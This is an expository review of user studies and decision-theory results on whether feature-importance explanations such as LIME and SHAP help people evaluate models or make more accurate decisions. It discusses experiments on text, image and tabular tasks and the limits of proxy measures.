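Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. Mechanical Turk workers saw six documents, with each classifier's six most important words side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 workers. When LIME supplied the words, 89% chose the cleaned classifier if submodular pick had selected the documents and 75% if they were selected at random, according to Madsen and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%. The choice of documents evidently affected the results, since a 14-point gap is unlikely to be chance with groups of this size.

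The experiment had no group that judged the classifiers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the 89% came from LIME. Workers also did well in the other conditions, which used a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction flips. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people failed to notice the problem after looking at many of a model's mistakes on the same discussion posts. That suggests the documents alone would not have been enough.

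Most workers said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words. This rule works when the words that make sense to people are the ones that predict well on new data. It would have misled them about the hotel reviews, where "Chicago" looks irrelevant but helps to identify fakes.

### Removing words and spotting snow

In the second experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to repair the original religion classifier. Each worker saw ten highlighted words in each of ten documents and marked the ones the classifier should stop using. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers then repeated the task on each of these, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250.

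Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so repairing each classifier took just under 11 minutes. Submodular pick again beat random selection, leading workers to remove about 200 words instead of 157. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200. The evidence for this use is fairly strong because the experiment measured the retrained model's accuracy on new data rather than people's opinions of it.

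For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the model mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

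| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The jump from 12 to 25 is large, but some of it may come from seeing the photographs a second time, since no comparison group answered twice without explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the only model tested was a bad one. An explanation that made people distrust every model would have produced the same result.

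These results are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But a person deciding one case needs to know whether that prediction is wrong, and a list of the model's bad reasons may not help them tell. The snow detector relied on the background for its eight correct answers as well as its two mistakes, so someone who saw only the highlighted snow would have had the same grounds for rejecting a correct "wolf" as an incorrect one. Similarly, the original religion classifier was right about 57.3% of the new pages, and knowing that it is unreliable doesn't identify the 42.7% it got wrong.

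### Predicting what a model will do

Other researchers tested whether explanations help people understand a model well enough to predict its output, a property called *simulatability*. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that earlier tests were often too easy. LIME's display can include the model's predicted probability, so anyone shown the explanation for a case can read the model's output from it.

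They fixed this with two tests. In the *forward* test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the *counterfactual* test, students saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and compared LIME with four other methods on movie reviews and on census records used to predict income.

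| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Movie reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to +10.6 |

Only one of the ten combinations of method and data, LIME on census records, showed a clear improvement. That result rests on 179 answers from a few students and has a p-value of 0.014. If none of the methods helped, at least one of ten independent comparisons would have a p-value this low about one time in eight. The result for movie reviews is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

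*Evaluating Explainable AI* includes examples that suggest why text is harder. One review reads "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The altered version changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had scored as positive. Most students who saw the explanation correctly predicted that the output would not change. In another review, replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the prediction from positive to negative. LIME had listed all three original words but given them small weights, so nothing in the explanation suggested that changing them would matter. LIME's score for a word also gives no information about the effect of the word that replaces it.

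Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME was among the highest-rated methods, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. Similarly, in a small study in *LIMEtree* (2020), every participant found LIME easy or very easy to use, but they answered 25% more questions correctly with a decision tree than with LIME's scores.

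*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a trained algorithm. With LIME, the algorithm correctly predicted the model's output 94.2% of the time after 16 training examples, compared with 82.3% without explanations. But it received the explanation for each case it was predicting, a shortcut that Hase and Bansal had designed their forward test to prevent. Its high score shows that LIME's numbers contain the model's output, which people don't need when that output is already on the screen.

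*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP. The 46 participants, all with experience in machine learning or data science, predicted whether a model would classify Boston homes as low-, medium- or high-priced. In a trial run, people had ignored the explanations and relied on what they already knew about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This change measured more directly what the explanations convey, but it removed knowledge that people would use in a real decision.

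After seeing three examples with explanations, participants predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. LIME users were right in 20 of 48 attempts and SHAP users in 15 of 44, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. The researchers then added explanations of other mistakes and of cases close to the boundary between classes, and correct predictions rose to 31 of 48 for LIME and 23 of 44 for SHAP. The second round repeated the same questions about the same two homes, so practice may account for part of the gain. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can be used to compare LIME with SHAP but not to show that either one helped.

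Participants' complaints suggest that the software displays scores poorly. LIME's bins confused them because one low-priced home's explanation listed F1 as below 0.26 and another's listed it as between 0.26 and 0.36. SHAP's charts changed scale from one home to the next, so a long bar could represent a tiny effect. With LIME, participants' confidence in their answers was unrelated to how well they scored.

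### Why predicting the model is not the same as deciding well

A person who receives a model's advice can already see its prediction, so being able to forecast that prediction is useful only if the same understanding helps the person notice the model's errors. Hase and Bansal's forward test separates these two skills, because the researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time. A student who knew every right answer and assumed that the model would give it would have predicted only half of the outputs correctly. If a student instead predicted every output correctly and then adopted those outputs as decisions, only half of the decisions would have been correct.

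*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to actual decision tasks. A *proxy task*, such as predicting the model's output, is an artificial substitute for the decision that researchers care about. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers created both kinds of explanation themselves, without using LIME. The ingredient list is closer to a LIME explanation, though it has no scores.

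In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
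| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

The first experiment alone would have suggested that the two explanations work equally well. But when people made real decisions, those shown ingredient lists followed 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 37% for those shown similar meals. People's preferences also reversed between the two tasks, and those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though these led them to follow more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They compared only two explanations on one subject, so their work shows that a proxy task can mislead but not how often it does.

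The explanations helped people decide more accurately overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. But they would have done about as well by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

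## Can an explanation tell people anything they could not already see?

A person who has read a hotel review and seen the model's prediction already has the material LIME uses to compute its highlights. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader in this position would gain nothing from the highlights. Real people can gain from them, but only because they overlook some of the evidence or use it badly.

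### The ideal reader

The proof starts from statistical decision theory, which describes a decision in four parts.

- The *state* is the fact the decision maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease.
- The *actions* are the available choices, such as ordering a biopsy or not.
- The *utility* is a score for each combination of action and state.
- The *signals* are everything the decision maker sees before choosing. Here they are the features X, the prediction Ŷ and sometimes an explanation Z.

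In one of the paper's examples, a doctor loses 100 points for ordering a needless biopsy, 10 for not ordering a biopsy, and none for ordering a biopsy that finds the disease. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy only when the probability of disease is above 90%.

The ideal reader knows how often every combination of signals and states occurs. After seeing the signals, this reader works out the probability of each state by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The reader's average score with signals V is

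R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where *u*(a, s) is the utility of action *a* in state *s*. With no signals, the reader has only the base rates, and the score is R(∅).

Although nobody makes decisions the way the ideal reader does, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) defends the ideal reader as an upper bound. Researchers usually don't know how limited a particular person's information or reasoning is, but they can calculate the best score that anyone could reach with the same signals.

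### Proposition 1

Guo and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ), which means that the ideal reader scores the same with or without the explanation.

In this invented example, 100 people apply to a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses income and debt, but weights income so heavily that it predicts default for everyone with a low income. The screen highlights each feature that pushed the model towards its prediction. A decision is correct if the bank refuses someone who would default or approves someone who would repay.

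| Income | Debt | Applicants | Would default | Model's prediction | Highlighted | Best decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 30 | 24 | Default | Income, debt | Refuse | 24 |
| Low | Low | 20 | 8 | Default | Income | Approve | 12 |
| High | High | 20 | 6 | Repay | Income | Approve | 14 |
| High | Low | 30 | 2 | Repay | Income, debt | Approve | 28 |

A loan officer who knows only that 40 of the 100 would default does best by approving everyone, and gets 60 decisions right. Following the model gets 74 right. The ideal reader sees both features, knows that most applicants with low income and low debt repay, and approves them, which gets 78 right. The highlights can't improve on this. Everyone in the second row has the same highlight, so it doesn't separate the 8 who would default from the 12 who would repay.

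The general proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951. One signal is a *garbling* of another if it can be produced from the other, by calculation or by adding random noise, without knowing the state. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the actions and utilities. Software can compute the explanation from the features and the prediction, so adding it to them can't raise a reader's best possible score. It can't lower that score either, because the reader can ignore it. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this result, because the random seed is unrelated to whether an applicant will default.

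The argument doesn't depend on faithfulness, so a more accurate version of LIME would be just as useless to the ideal reader. The prediction itself would be useless to that reader too, because the model also computes it from the features. Yet the experiment on photographs of meals showed that predictions help people. Proposition 1 is therefore no evidence that explanations fail in practice. It shows that they can help people only where people fall short of the ideal reader.

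### How an explanation can help a real person

People can fall short of the ideal by missing part of the evidence. A loan officer who never looks at debt will refuse everyone with a low income and make 74 correct decisions. When the screen highlights income but not debt, the officer may notice that this applicant's debt is low and approve the loan. If the officer did so in every such case, correct decisions would rise to 78. The explanation would have directed the officer's attention to information already in the file, without adding any.

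A person can also know the odds and still choose badly, perhaps from haste. Guo and colleagues suggest that such a person can use LIME or SHAP to judge whether a prediction is right, by checking whether the high-scoring features are the ones they would have relied on themselves. But this check can mislead. An officer who considers low income a good reason to refuse a loan will be reassured by the highlight for all 20 applicants in the second row, although the model is wrong about 12 of them.

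Both routes assume that the explanation is easier to use than the features. Ten coloured words are quicker to read than a whole review, but working out whether they suggest the review is genuine may be no easier than judging the review itself.

Evidence suggests that people leave a lot of information unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo and colleagues analysed people's judgements about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only 30%. An explanation could help people use more of this information, though these figures don't show that it would. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes designing explanations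 that draw attention to signals that the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions do not.

Extra information can make decisions worse when examining evidence takes effort. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational person who receives advice and then chooses how much more evidence to examine, given the effort required. In one of their examples, a treatment greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps mild ones and harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip further tests that would have improved the decision, which saves effort but makes treatment decisions worse on average. Chen, Lin and Huang proved that this can't happen when there are only two states, such as genuine and deceptive. Their theorems concern advice rather than explanations, but an explanation that makes a prediction look well founded could discourage further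 checking in the same way.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, each the difference between two scores. In the table below, the loan officer working alone decides based only on income.

| Value | What it compares | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | The ideal reader with the features, and with base rates only | 78 − 60 = 18 |
| Human-complementary | The ideal reader with the person's own decision and the features, and with the person's decision only | 78 − 74 = 4 |
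| Behavioral | Real people with the explanation, and without it | Requires an experiment |

The theoretical value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most anyone could gain by telling one case from another. It doesn't depend on the explanation, so LIME's highlights and randomly chosen ones have the same theoretical value on the same task. If this value is small, even a perfect explanation could achieve little by helping people read the features.

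The human-complementary value is lower when people's own judgements already reflect much of the information in the features. In the paper's house-price example, knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material reduces the ideal reader's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the ideal reader already has a human estimate of the price, the features reduce the error by only 9 points. An explanation that helped people extract more from those features would therefore have much less than 24.2 points to add.

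The behavioral value is the gain over the advice-only baseline. It can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by ignoring the evidence and always making the same choice.

Jessica Hullman, one of the paper's three authors, recommends in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that researchers first check that the theoretical and human-complementary values are high, then run the experiment and compare its result with both. This would make disappointing results easier to interpret. If loan officers made 75 correct decisions with highlights and 74 without, they would have gained one of the 4 additional correct decisions available. If 20 had been available, the same gain would suggest a poor explanation or poor training.

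The calculated values are less exact than the definitions. Almost every hotel review is unique, so an ideal reader who knew the whole dataset would recognise each one and never make a mistake. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and give the ideal reader only the group. They warn that the result may not be a true upper limit for people who see the original review or image, because it contains details that the grouping removed. The values also depend on the utility. For example, doctors may consider a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one, so Guo and colleagues also show how to calculate the lowest theoretical value over a wide range of scoring rules.

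### The medical and model-audit examples

Guo and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They apply the measures to earlier experiments on deceptive reviews and sentiment, to a medical decision, and to an audit of a language model.

The medical example uses chest radiographs from a large hospital dataset. The decision is whether to order an invasive procedure for a patient who may have cardiac dysfunction, and the patient's blood tests determine the right answer. Guo and colleagues trained an image model to predict the condition and explained its predictions in several ways. LIME and SHAP scored parts of the image. The example-based explanations showed the most similar radiographs, including one for which the model made the same prediction and one for which it made the opposite.

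They then calculated how much information the ideal reader could get from each explanation alone. LIME and SHAP provided less than the example-based explanations. This is probably because a similar radiograph gives an idea of what the patient's whole image looks like, while a set of scores mainly shows which regions influenced the model.

This ranks the explanations as substitutes for the radiograph. A doctor normally has the radiograph, and Proposition 1 implies that all of the explanations would then add nothing for an ideal reader. The explanation that helps a real doctor most could be one that points to an overlooked patch of the image, even if it conveys little by itself. Measuring each explanation alone can also miss what it adds to a prediction. In the loan example, the ideal reader would make 60 correct decisions with the highlights alone, no better than with base rates, but 78 with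 the highlights and the prediction together.

In the medical example, a rule-based classifier simulated the human decisions from findings in radiologists' written reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. The example therefore gives no evidence about how doctors would respond to LIME, SHAP or similar cases.

The audit example applies the same method to a different kind of explanation. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A judge saw an input text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model was the toxic one. Sometimes the judge also saw descriptions of one to five internal features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activity rather than inputs. The descriptions raised the judge's accuracy by between zero and four percentage points. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, that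 had also written the descriptions, so the result shows little about human auditors.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's advice. In its main example, an AI reports whether a path leads to the exit of a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The two together can then do better than either alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the person. This check can only confirm that a valid path exists, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there is none.

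Highlighted text sometimes allows a similar check. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the person can confirm the answer at a glance. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a film review praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may describe the AI's reasoning perfectly, but a person who reads only those words will accept the mistake. For a single decision, they therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability.

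They also point out that a model can be wrong for a plausible reason, and then the explanation raises no suspicion. Spotting a bad reason may not help either, since a model can be right for a bad reason, as the snow detector often was. Even someone who doesn't reject a correct answer because of a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only one of the 18 tasks that used importance scores, and in that task it also happened when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. They also used complementarity as their test, so a task counts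 as a failure if the explanation improved on advice alone but the team still did no better than the AI.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) had reached a related result in a different way in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They proved that when people can see a prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them judge the case or spot the model's errors unless they have some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the prediction is the best the model can make. Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. Highlighting "basketball" tells the alien that the model links this string of characters with sport, but not whether the article is really about sport.

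People usually know more than the alien, and Chen and colleagues describe how that knowledge can make an explanation useful. Someone may recognise that a feature is irrelevant, or that the model has linked it to the outcome in the wrong direction. But such intuitions can be wrong, as "Chicago" in the hotel reviews shows. Among other things, Chen and colleagues propose telling people how accurate the model is, for example how often it is right when "Chicago" is an important feature. In the loan example, income alone points to default for 20 applicants, and the model is right about only 8 of them. Telling people this would be more useful than showing them the highlight.

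Guo and colleagues object that Fok and Weld's requirement is too strict. They agree that a person with no knowledge of the task or the model would need an explanation that contains information about the right answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. But they argue that anyone with some knowledge can benefit from an explanation even if it doesn't prove anything. The benefit depends on how well the person's understanding of the features fits the explanation, and on the mistakes they would make without it.

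The objection is right in principle, and the maze supports it. An ideal reader could work out the drawn path from the maze alone, so Proposition 1 applies to the path as much as to LIME. The path still helps because people can check a path faster than they can find one. But the two positions are fairly close, since Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can help by making checks easier. A highlight that gives readers good reason to doubt a prediction is a weak form of verification. How much importance scores help therefore depends on whether people's doubts match the model's errors. In a maze they nearly always will, because everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall. Most readers of hotel reviews have no similar rule for which words should count.

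### What the theorem leaves open

Proposition 1 applies only to readers who have all of the model's inputs. If the loan officer sees the prediction but not the applicant's file, following the prediction gives 74 correct decisions. If the screen also highlights "income" but not "debt", an officer who knows how the system works can infer that the applicant's debt is low. Approving such applicants raises the total to 78. An explanation can therefore convey new information when the inputs are hidden or too numerous to read, or when an interface shows only a few chosen features.

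People may also have information that the model lacks. A loan officer might learn in conversation that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job. An ideal reader would still learn nothing new from the highlights, but they can help a real officer see that the prediction depends on an income figure that is about to change. In such cases the theoretical value no longer limits how well people can do, because it is based only on the features the model uses.

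The ideal reader also knows exactly how the features relate to the outcome, which real readers often don't. *Explaining Models*, an economic theory paper, studies a decision maker who sees the inputs but can't understand the true model that connects them to the outcome, so someone else has to explain it with a simpler model. If the decision maker wants the best average result, an explanation based on ordinary linear regression is as good as understanding the true model. But if they want to protect against the worst case, no explanation helps. LIME also fits a linear formula, but around a single case and to a model that may itself be wrong, so the finding about average results doesn't directly apply to LIME.

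Finally, the framework needs a utility that captures what matters in the decision and past data that resemble future cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions meet neither condition, such as choosing which unconventional start-up to fund. A reader of Hullman's post gave the example of a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle, even if the prediction of default was accurate. If the decision is scored by repayment, the explanation made it worse, but the officer might reasonably disagree with that measure.

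## Do importance explanations make ordinary participants more accurate?

In most randomised experiments with members of the public, people who saw a model's prediction and an explanation based on its most important features were no more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone. The clearest exception is Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in which highlighting the ten most important words raised accuracy by about 10 points, though highlighting ten random words also raised it by 7.

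### Real and random highlights

Lai and Tan assigned 80 Mechanical Turk workers to each condition. Each worker went through three training examples and then judged 20 reviews.

| What the worker saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and prediction | 61.9% |
| Review, prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Review, prediction and ten highlighted words | 72.5% |
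| Review, prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

Workers who saw the model's prediction without highlights were 61.9% accurate, and adding highlights raised accuracy by 10.6 points. The gain would appear to be 21.4 points when compared with workers who saw only the review, but about half of that came from the prediction. One sentence about the model's accuracy helped slightly more than the highlights did. Every group was less accurate than a worker who followed all the predictions would have been.

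In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment using their measure of how much an explanation changes real people's decisions.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random highlights | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The first two gains match the differences from 61.9% in the original results, so the baseline is workers who saw the prediction without an explanation or a statement of accuracy. Guo and colleagues highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in a linear model, as Lai and Tan had done. They explain this in an appendix, although their main text attributes the highlights to LIME. The experiment therefore tested scores that describe the model exactly, without LIME's sampling noise or dependence on kernel width. Even these scores did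 only slightly better than random highlights, and the two intervals overlap.

Random highlights contain no information about which words matter, so most of the gain can't have come from understanding the model. Apparently people follow a prediction more readily when it comes with something that looks like a reason. Workers followed 78.7% of predictions with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones. Lai and Tan take this statistically significant difference as a sign that people found useful information in the real highlights.

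But workers followed predictions more often with real highlights, and that is enough to explain their higher accuracy. If they had followed right and wrong predictions equally often, 71.2% of their decisions would have been correct with real highlights and 67.3% with random ones. That gap of about 4 points is at least as large as the 3-point gap in the reanalysis.

There is also no clear sign that the real highlights helped workers catch mistakes. Workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, and this difference was statistically significant with random highlights but not with real ones. However, only about 200 of the 1,600 judgements in each condition involved a wrong prediction, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

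Other additions to the screen had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan told workers that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, the workers still did significantly better than those who saw the prediction alone. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers added that 50% means being correct 5 times out of 10.

Highlights without a prediction helped only slightly, and perhaps only because of the training examples. One worker reported looking for "my" and "I" because the deceptive example contained many of them. Guo and colleagues estimate that the decisions of people without explanations reflected only about a fifth of the information in the reviews.

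Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, also used random scores as a placebo, but for a different decision. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers bar charts of importance scores from two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the right choice. Some workers saw explanations of models with 19 numerical features, and others saw models with eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories.

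| Scores shown | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

Guessing should give 50%, but workers with random scores got 60.2% right on the larger models. The researchers suspect that these workers chose whichever model had the smaller error on the example shown, though they were told not to rely on it. That rule gives the right answer for six of the ten examples with the larger models and five of the ten with the smaller ones, which fits the results well. Compared with these random scores, which served as a placebo, SHAP improved accuracy by about 9 points for the larger models and 3 for the smaller ones. Comparing SHAP with guessing instead would have put the gain for the larger models at almost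 20 points.

Dinu and colleagues also varied the number of features on the chart from 1 to 19 and found no effect on people's choices. Their experiment measured whether people can choose a model, as the original LIME experiment with two religion classifiers did, and it had no advice-only condition. It is therefore weak evidence about decisions on single cases, but it shows that people can appear to benefit from an explanation when they are using something else on the screen.

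### Tasks where people are as good as the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In all of them, the model alone outperformed people using it. When people estimated house prices, for example, their average error was $331,000 without help and $232,000 with a model and its explanations, but the model's own error was $200,000. An explanation can improve results like these just by persuading people to follow the model.

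The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers selected reviews so that the model was right about 84% of them. People alone had scored 87% and 85% in pilot tests. On the LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers, and about 100 completed each condition. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the model.

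LIME supplied the highlights for the reviews. The baseline was stricter than Lai and Tan's because it included the model's confidence as well as its prediction. Some participants saw only the words that supported the prediction, while others also saw words that supported the opposite answer. A third, "adaptive" version showed the opposing words only when the model's confidence was low. The researchers also tested phrases picked by a member of their team, as an upper limit on how good highlights could be.

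None of these improved accuracy significantly. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the prediction and confidence, and 88% with LIME's highlights for the predicted answer. Guo and colleagues obtained these effects when they reanalysed the data:

| Highlights | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the predicted answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
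| Words for both answers | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Adaptive | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Expert-selected phrases | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

The 95% intervals in brackets rule out a gain of more than about 2 points, so the lack of improvement isn't due to a shortage of participants. The only interval that clearly excludes zero shows a small loss. The results for expert-selected phrases suggest that a more accurate version of LIME would not have helped much on these reviews.

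On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show these opposite effects. On the book reviews, people shown the highlights did about 5% better than the baseline when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the model less after seeing such obvious errors.

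People and the model achieved complementarity without explanations. Together they scored 89% on beer reviews, compared with 84% for the model alone and 82% for unaided participants in the main experiment. Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it included adaptive highlights chosen by the expert, compared with 57% when they saw only its prediction and confidence.

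The LSAT explanations were short written arguments, because highlighting words can't show that one statement contradicts another. They did not improve accuracy either. A later experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reused these expert explanations and compared them with explanations by ChatGPT-5. Each of 80 participants answered ten LSAT questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly.

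| Help given | Correct AI answers accepted | AI mistakes corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, and people who read them did better than the AI alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers and 8 from correcting more of its mistakes, so persuasion accounts for much of the gain but not all of it. With only 20 people per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain. The result also isn't evidence that importance scores help, because a set of coloured words doesn't give readers steps they can check against the question, as a written argument does.

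### Decisions from tables of facts

Highlighting is a natural way to explain a text, but many real decisions depend on a table of facts about a person. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) gave 300 Mechanical Turk workers such decisions. Half judged whether people in census records had a high income, and the rest judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. Within each group, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

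The AI was correct about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. On income, seeing its prediction made participants significantly more accurate, but adding an explanation made no further significant difference (p = 0.28). On reoffending, even the prediction didn't help significantly. Participants were already correct 63.7% of the time without help, so they had little to gain from the AI.

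The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also tested rules rather than importance scores. The method they call "anchor LIME" is Anchors, whose rules list a few facts that are enough to determine the model's prediction.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw importance scores as red and green highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as a written description. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

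Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestion. That figure combines all the conditions, including the one without explanations, so it doesn't show what the explanations added. The researchers instead analysed how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their own. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with written descriptions. Highlights had no significant effect. Across all conditions, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong.

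These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for written descriptions runs from about 2 to 22. The comparison also mixes the effect of the display with the effect of a different AI. Spillner and colleagues tested highlights and no explanations in a first round, where they fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and worked backwards to produce the scores. They tested bar charts and written descriptions in a second round, using a real model and SHAP.

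Many participants barely read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on 44.8% of them. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. But the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to keep reading. People generally took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them.

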